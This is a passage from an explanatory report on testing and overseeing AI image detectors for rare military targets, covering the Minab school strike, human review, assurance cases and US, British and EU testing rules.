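An analyst can reject a quarry in five seconds, and officers reportedly often spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's junior suspects. Comparing the tile with older images, looking for wheel tracks and checking what else is known about the place could easily take five minutes. At that pace, an agency that repeats the search daily would need about 11 analysts working eight-hour days to check every tile once. A compromise is to glance at every tile and spend five minutes on each of the most promising 100, which takes just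 under ten hours in total, but analysts may miss the launchers that are hardest to recognise at a glance.

Without software, no one would review most images. According to CSIS, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. CSIS also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

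Faster data gathering can reduce the number of staff needed without cutting the time for careful thought, but the available figures suggest that it doesn't explain all of that saving. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Even if the software did all the gathering, 20 people could do at most a third as much analysis. The figures are too rough to prove that targets now get less scrutiny.

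Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks operators already have too little time to check that a target is legitimate. He told Newsweek that the window is "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total at no more than 168. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016.

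American officials have anonymously told several news organisations that the United States carried out the strike. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June that he didn't think it was the Americans. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its own investigation.

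Most accounts agree that the target record was out of date. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. An official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

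The role of AI is disputed. Officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on the Maven Smart System. Staff had entered the site into Maven along with other candidate targets, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

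Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and others who blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. They told him that reviewers would have checked the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless those reviewers compared current satellite images with older ones, they had little reason to doubt the record. Albergotti was writing in March, before details of the Pentagon review came out, but later reports also focused on human failures.

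The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a harsher version that three sources gave CNN. They said the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both this and Bloomberg's account can be true, since software can warn that a record is old without detecting that its contents are wrong. If both are right, the system had handed a doubtful case to people and they did not look into it.

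None of this is evidence of a model error in the sense used for the launcher detector. No published account shows that an image recogniser classified the school as a military building. People had entered the wrong description years earlier, and the software appears to have processed it as entered. Even a recogniser with perfect recall would not have corrected the record unless somebody had run it on a current image and compared the result with the record. Conformal prediction would not have helped either, because it measures uncertainty about a classifier's output, not about a database entry.

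The strike shows how several layers of review can fail together. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong because their records are out of date. A reviewer who checks the targets against those records will approve all ten, and so will a second and a third. If one reviewer instead compares each target with a current image and recognises 80% of the changes, that reviewer will remove eight of the ten. At five minutes a target, checking all 1,000 this way takes 83 hours, or one day's work for 11 people.

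Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the first day's strikes left less time for further checks. But the Minab compound had probably been on a target list long before the war, so it could have been checked earlier. Staffing may have mattered as much as speed. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

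### When human review protects

The strongest recent evidence that people and AI can search images well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the software marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In results published in 2026, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in the false alarm rate.

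The agency wants roughly that arrangement, with the most suspicious images getting the most attention. But the cancer screening had advantages that a launcher search lacks. At least one radiologist read every scan, cancer was about 250 times as common as launchers are in the million tiles, and the developers had many confirmed cancers to learn from. Later diagnoses also revealed which cancers the radiologists had missed, whereas a missed launcher may never be discovered.

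Adding a person doesn't always help. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone outperformed people. A reviewer therefore needs to be good at something the detector does badly, such as recognising a playground beside a barracks.

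The reviewer also needs separate evidence. Suppose an analyst accepts 90% of the 18 real launchers and 2% of the 1,000 false alarms. That leaves about 16 launchers and 20 false alarms, so precision rises from 1.8% before review to 45%, which is still far too low for a strike. If a second analyst must also agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 15 launchers and less than one false alarm remain, and precision is 97%. If the second analyst instead accepts half of the false alarms the first accepted, ten remain and precision is only about 60%. Giving the second analyst a radar image, or a photograph from another day, may help more than adding a third reader of the same picture.

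The person deciding also needs time and the authority to overrule the system. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because five missiles made no sense as a first strike and partly because ground radar had not confirmed them. He had knowledge that the satellite system lacked, and he was willing to contradict it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile crew had about one minute to decide whether their system was right to identify an approaching object as an enemy missile. They fired, and the object was a British Tornado with two men on board. A British inquiry found that the training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system.

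Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, puts most weight on assessing the results of a strike. He told O'Connor that without this assessment, an armed force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. For the launcher search, this means following up a sample of the detections that analysts rejected as well as those they accepted. Software can also help to check people's work. After Minab, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some inconsistencies.

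### What the rules ask of people

Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). US policy requires human judgement, which is broader than approval but also vaguer. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), replaced a 2012 version and requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

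The directive permits weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator, though many of these need approval from senior officials first. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The directive is about weapons, so it's unclear how far it applies to a platform like Maven, which recommends targets to people who then choose the weapon.

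In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The new version was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording still seems to be in force. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to speed up AI adoption while keeping systems controllable and people accountable. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of a hasty rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would deal with any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement.

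Michael Horowitz, who ran the nine-country experiment with Kahn, was the Pentagon official responsible for the previous update. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that Congress could usefully put the human role into law. A Senate committee approved a bill in June that would do this by requiring systems to let people supervise them, step in and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. These records would make it much easier to find out which person or system had relied on a stale entry. Liang reports that the House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

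International talks have produced less agreement. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2025, 42 states told the group they wanted "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Britain has used the same phrase but interprets it as "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or requires the reviewer to consult a second source.

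The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. It was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, and in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the states had not agreed on a definition of them.

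## Assurance cases and official testing rules

An official who has to approve the launcher detector needs to see the results on labels, recall, false alarms and analysts in one place, along with the gaps in those results. Engineers usually present these in an assurance case.

### How an assurance case works

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the detector finds at least 40% of launchers on dry ground". Evidence is a record relevant to the claim, such as the result of a test in which the detector found eight of ten launchers. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including any assumptions. Here the assumptions would be that the ten launchers resemble those in the search area and that the developers never tuned the detector on them.

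The main claim is usually too broad for any one test, so engineers split it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each. The agency's main claim might be "The detector is fit to pick out tiles for an analyst in searches of dry ground, provided nobody orders a strike based on its output alone." A short case for this claim could look like the following.

| Claim | Evidence | How many examples it rests on |
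|---|---|---|
| The launcher labels are correct | Two analysts read all 40 images separately | Few, but the analysts checked every one |
| The detector finds at least 40% of launchers on dry ground | It found eight of ten test launchers (95% interval 44% to 97%) | **Few:** ten images, perhaps of four vehicles |
| It responds to the launcher and not to the gravel | Its scores drop when developers cover the launcher with a patch of ground | **Few:** the same ten images |
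| The test launchers resemble those in the search area | Notes on how analysts found each image | **Few:** about 15 vehicles, found through tips and luck |
| Analysts can cope with the false alarms | 20 false alarms on 10,000 empty chips, or about 1,200 to 3,100 per million | Many |
| Analysts recognise a launcher when they see one | Known launcher tiles slipped into their queue | **Few:** analysts soon remember them |
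| The system gives a warning when the images change | The share of tiles flagged as unfamiliar, region by region | Many, and they need no labels |

The case has strong evidence about false alarms but little about detecting launchers. Some claims also depend on others. If the test launchers don't resemble those in the search area, detecting eight out of ten no longer supports the claim about recall, even if the count is accurate.

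Doubts about individual claims also add up. Suppose an assessor gives each of the four claims marked "few" a 90% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 40%, the sum of the four doubts, so the chance that all four are true is at least 60%. If the claims are independent, that chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To be 95% confident in all four together without assuming independence, an assessor needs almost 99% confidence in each.

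Even so, this case may be good enough for its stated use. A detector that finds 44% of launchers still gives analysts leads they would not otherwise have, and they can check each one. The detector would be a poor basis for telling a commander that a region contains no launchers, because it might have missed more than half of any that were there. An agency that wants to make that claim needs a separate case with much better evidence on recall.

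Assurance cases can go badly wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case about safety) was full of errors and had missed the hazard, partly because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. People who set out to support a claim tend to collect evidence in its favour, and wishful thinking is easy with only ten test images. One protection is to write beside each claim what would make it false, and to pay someone outside the project to look for it.

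### How much data is enough

The University of York's 2021 guidance on assuring machine learning, AMLAS, is the best-known attempt to turn this method into a procedure. It has six stages, from defining the system's role to deploying the model, and each produces part of the argument. Developers following AMLAS write down their data requirements under four headings and justify them.

- **Relevance.** The images should match the intended use, so close-up photographs of launchers on parade would not count for much in a satellite search.
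- **Completeness.** The images should cover the conditions that the system will meet, such as snow and nets.
- **Accuracy.** The labels and boxes should be right.
- **Balance.** No important class or condition should be badly underrepresented.

The guidance's worked example, a car that detects pedestrians, calls for a "sufficient range" of surroundings but leaves the developers to decide and defend what is sufficient. Dstl is no more exact about testing, because its rule of thumb about thousands of examples covers only training. Leaving the number open is reasonable, since the right number depends on the claim. An agency with only ten test launchers can therefore fully follow either body's advice, as long as it claims no more than ten can support.

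Dong, Zhao, Huang and colleagues, two of them from Dstl, published a more quantitative method in 2023. It combines a reliability estimate with an operational profile, which describes how often the system will meet each kind of input in use. They divide all possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often an input will fall in each cell, and test how often the model gets inputs in that cell wrong. Then they add up the results:

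chance of error on the next input = sum over cells of (share of inputs in the cell × error rate in the cell)

The sum then becomes evidence for a claim about the component, and that claim supports another about the whole vehicle. The method was tried on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles.

A crude version for the launcher might use three cells. Suppose 70% of launchers stand in the open, where the detector misses 5% of them; 20% stand at the edge of woodland, where it misses 30%; and 10% stand under nets, where it misses 80%. The overall miss rate is 3.5% + 6% + 8% = 17.5%, so recall is 82.5%. Nearly half of the misses come from the tenth of launchers under nets.

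The profile is the weak point when examples are scarce. If the 10% comes from four netted launchers among the 40 images, the 95% interval for the share under nets runs from about 3% to 24%. Recall could then be anywhere between 73% and 87%, even if the three miss rates were known exactly. The agency would also have estimated the miss rate under nets from four launchers at most. The archive probably understates how common nets are, because analysts are less likely to have found the netted launchers. The method is still worth using because the agency must write down an assumption that a single average would hide.

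### Manual 5000.101 and its four datasets

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). They cover operational testing, in which typical military users try a system under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack and damages its targets. The manual divides data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | May developers see it? |
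|---|---|---|
| Training | To build the model, never to measure operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | To check learning and tune settings | Yes |
| Test | To measure the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes, developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | To measure operational performance on unfamiliar data | No |

The independent test set must include both new conditions and conditions like those in the training data, and must allow for faulty inputs. It may contain real images, synthetic images or both. The programme must appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the set.

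An agency with 40 launcher images could follow all these rules by using 20 for training, six for validation, six for the shared test and eight for the independent test. If the detector then found the launchers in all eight independent test images, the agency could claim with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 69%.

The manual says that the independent test set must have "no common instance" with the other three. If an instance is one image, the rule allows one photograph of a launcher to be in the independent set and another, taken the same day, to be in one of the other sets. A careful tester would separate the sets by vehicle and site, which the wording doesn't clearly require. With 15 launchers, this separation might leave three for the independent test.

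Testers must also define what makes a test adequate, and the manual suggests two kinds of measure. One compares the test data with the training data to see how diverse the test data are. The other checks whether combinations of features that occur in the field also occur in the test data.

Such measures are useful, but they don't replace a count of targets. Suppose the testers care about four yes-or-no features: snow, a net, woodland and a raised missile. Each pair of features can combine in four ways, and there are six pairs, which makes 24 combinations. Five well-chosen launchers can cover all 24:

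| Launcher | Snow | Net | Woodland | Missile raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

This test would cover 100% of pairs. But even if a detector found all five, the result would show only that its recall was at least 55%. The test would also include snow without a net just once.

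The manual's procedures don't give a minimum number of examples. They call for "robust statistical analysis" and require test plans to include measures such as precision and recall, but they don't specify how narrow the confidence intervals for those measures should be. A single minimum for every system would make little sense, because 29 launchers might be too few to test a detector that guides a weapon but more than necessary for one that only prompts another satellite pass. The manual could still have required testers to report the number of independent targets and a confidence interval. This would take almost no effort and would show a decision maker at once how limited the evidence was.

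The manual also mentions growing the independent test set, but only in a list of things that testing of the model "may include". It does require the test plan to describe how the programme will develop and maintain the set. If the agency confirmed five new launchers a year and reserved all of them for testing, its independent set would take just over four years to grow from eight images to 29. The new launchers would also have to come from sources other than the detector.

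Several other provisions deal with problems that small datasets make worse. Testers must account for how the same training data can produce different models on different runs. Test plans must state which data are real and which are synthetic, and how the test data relate to the training data. Live-fire tests must cover data poisoning. After fielding, the programme needs a plan for spotting changes that call for new tests.

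The manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until testing methods for them mature. It therefore covers an ordinary launcher detector but not a chatbot that summarises the detections. This gap has become more important since 2024. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, a generative model, through Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the Iran campaign. The manual would apply to the image recognisers in such a system but not to the language model that ranks their output.

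The department had not revised the manual by July 2026. Its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still gave the original date of 9 December 2024 and no changes. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page of answers from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says the rules are not retroactive. They apply to new programmes, and to older ones when these next update their test plans. The office is phasing in the harder parts as it finishes guidebooks for them. The page also says reports will use statistical inference, including Bayesian models, to bring in evidence from earlier tests. That could help an agency with few launchers, provided it states its prior beliefs openly.

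### The 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's non-binding guidebook of February 2025 covers developmental testing, which happens before operational testing, while engineers are still building the system. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, so testers may need a wider range of evidence to argue that the system is dependable. In effect it recommends an assurance case, and it says the documents from one should help safety officials decide whether service members may take part in operational tests.

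The guidebook's most useful advice for rare targets is to ask early whether enough data exist. Testers can do this before the Pentagon has compared alternative ways to meet the need. They should consider the quantity, quality and relevance of the data, whether the data cover the mission, and whether the contract gives the government the right to use them. One of the guidebook's questions is whether there are enough data to split into statistically representative training, validation and test sets. Forty images of 15 launchers are too few. An agency that knew this at the start could narrow its claim or budget for more images, and would be less tempted to overlook the problem than if it had already paid for a detector.

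The guidebook also warns about how the Pentagon pays developers. In its example, a contract rewards the builders of a chemical-attack detector for catching as many attacks as possible. Training then tends to raise the false alarm rate, perhaps until the device is unusable. A contract that rewarded recall on ten launchers would have the same fault. It would also encourage developers to focus on detecting the last missed launcher, although finding it would raise measured recall by ten percentage points and be only weak evidence of better real performance.

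Pentagon policy requires verification, validation and accreditation of the data behind a model. Verification checks whether the data are correct and properly labelled, and validation checks whether they suit the mission. The guidebook found no published procedures for machine learning models, in addition to the lack of official guidance on datasets noted earlier. Policy leaves the details to each military service and agency, so two of them could judge the same 40 images by different standards. The guidebook expects testers to insist that they themselves accredit any data reserved for independent tests.

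The first edition promised that later ones would say more about generative AI and about accrediting data and models. At a webinar in June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow invited people to help with a second version (*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025).

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI project and an ordinary software project through the Pentagon's main process for buying software. The process handled step-by-step delivery and general cybersecurity well, but it gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain it and dealing with declining performance. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps, but programme offices had to find and interpret them for themselves.

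Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the existing process. Their list of the main documents, compiled in November 2025, includes an older testing instruction but omits Manual 5000.101, so their findings may be slightly too harsh on testing. The omission also suggests that a busy programme office could easily miss the manual.

### NGA's accreditation of models

In September 2024, NGA launched a pilot to give image-recognition models a common form of approval. The pilot was called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (GEOINT means geospatial intelligence, which includes satellite imagery). According to NGA (2024), accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness" of the procedures for developing and testing a model. The agency hoped accreditation would manage risk, make models easier to share and speed up their adoption. By 2026, press reports described a 90-day accreditation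 process for industry.

Reviewing developers' methods is a sensible way to catch many of the faults that ruin small datasets. A reviewer can find out whether the same launcher appears in both training and test images, whether developers chose the threshold on the test set, and whether a second analyst checked the labels. These checks don't require more launchers, and the review also gives companies a reason to keep proper records.

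Accrediting a test procedure does not establish how well a particular model performs. Suppose two teams follow the same accredited procedure, one with 4,000 test images of trucks and the other with ten of launchers, and both measure a recall of 80%. If the truck images are independent, the first team knows its detector's recall to within about 1.2 percentage points. The second team's interval runs from 44% to 97%. A buyer who sees only that both models are accredited could assume they are equally well proven.

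Ninety days is enough time to read documents and rerun tests, but probably not to find another 20 launchers. The accreditation would be more informative if it came with the number of independent targets in the test, the interval and the conditions the test covered. Accreditation could itself become evidence if NGA later measured how accredited models performed in use. The share that met their performance targets would give assessors a basis for the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference. NGA would have to record results for rare and common targets separately.

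### Britain and the European Union

Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI. The American manual is mainly about testing, while JSP 936 also covers ethics, safety and legal duties throughout a system's life. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry. Teams have to show that their evidence is adequate for the intended use, and higher risks bring more scrutiny. Like Manual 5000.101, JSP 936 sets no minimum number of examples.

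The American manual is precise about who may see which dataset, so an outsider can check whether a programme has obeyed it. But a programme can obey it and still learn little about its detector. Under the British approach, reviewers assess more directly whether the evidence suits the use. This is better for a rare target, but it relies on their judgement. If none of them knows that finding ten out of ten targets supports a recall of only 74%, a confident presentation may satisfy them.

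The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military projects, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in May 2025. It draws on experts from governments, industry and research, and covers standards, verification, human factors, and ethical and legal questions. The paper is not binding, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The paper discusses general qualities of data, such as how well a dataset represents the conditions of use, but doesn't say how much data is needed. Its main value for rare targets may be a shared vocabulary, because countries that describe their data in the same way could more easily combine their few images of the same launcher.

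### Who checks that programmes follow the rules

The Pentagon's operational test office, created by Congress in 1983, oversees testing of the most important weapon programmes. Under Manual 5000.101, programmes on the office's oversight list need its director's approval for any departure from the rules. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law doesn't require.

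The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of Hegseth's order in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The Pentagon's testing office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, which cites the GAO report, the office was cut from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, and 90 programmes came off the list after the order.

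If the office added no programmes and filled all 30 posts, the load rose from about 1.6 programmes per civilian employee to 2.8. These figures are rough because the staff counts include administrators and leave out military personnel. The cut in programmes also overstates the loss of scrutiny, because some of the 90 had been cancelled or merged with others. The office had decided that the rest no longer needed oversight. Their developers still have to follow the manual but no longer need the director's approval to depart from it.

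Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now covered more programmes, or covered some in fields they didn't know well. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost secure workspace that it needs for classified programmes. To question a classified detector tested on ten images, a reviewer needs a secure room to view the images in and statistical training, without which they might accept 100% recall at face value.

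GAO suggested in its covering letter that lawmakers consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee classified programmes and those on the middle tier, a faster buying route. Some staff feared that the armed services could use that route to avoid certain tests. As of June 2026 the office was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload.

Oversight of the Pentagon's broader AI principles is also thin. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department in February and finds problems with staffing and collaboration. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts that month. That is 126 uses for each person, although the services and agencies do most of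 the detailed work. Eisner (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and a weapon for defeating camouflage. Officials said that the department's projects didn't always follow its AI guidelines closely.

### The argument over faster fielding

Hegseth argued that the test office's "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowed the delivery of good weapons, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. A new AI strategy in January 2026 went further and required the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. Manual 5000.101 is a departmental rule, so the board could presumably waive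 much of it, though not the operational tests that federal law requires for major weapons.

There are serious reasons to field a detector quickly. Analysts who wait for a perfect one go on searching by hand and miss launchers in the meantime, and an agency that insisted on 29 independent test launchers might never field anything. Slower testing also isn't always better. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and made 13 recommendations for bringing Pentagon policy closer to that practice.

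The strategy could ease the shortage of examples. The Department of War (2026) ordered its components to deliver catalogues of their data, at every level of classification, within 30 days. An agency with 40 launcher images might learn that another has a dozen more. The first agency should give some of the new images to testers before its developers see them.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. It increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to carry it out and gave it no money. They also think haste can be self-defeating,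 because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. Removing rules doesn't guarantee speed either, since the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

The 30-day target is for large commercial models and doesn't apply directly to a launcher detector. It would matter if the agency rebuilt its detector on each new model, because every rebuilt version would need a new test. If the agency reused the same images for those tests, the test set would need more launchers to rule out a lucky pass.

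Much of the disagreement is about whether users will notice mistakes after fielding. When a translation tool produces nonsense, its users notice and complain, so early release followed by quick repairs can work well. Analysts also see and reject the launcher detector's false alarms every day, but they don't see the launchers it misses, so months of use without a complaint would prove nothing about its recall.

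An agency that fields its detector early can reduce this problem by storing the score of every tile, including tiles that no analyst sees. If an intercepted message or a captured document later reveals where a launcher stood on a given day, testers can look up the score the detector gave that spot. Each such case gives the independent test set a launcher that the detector did not help to find.
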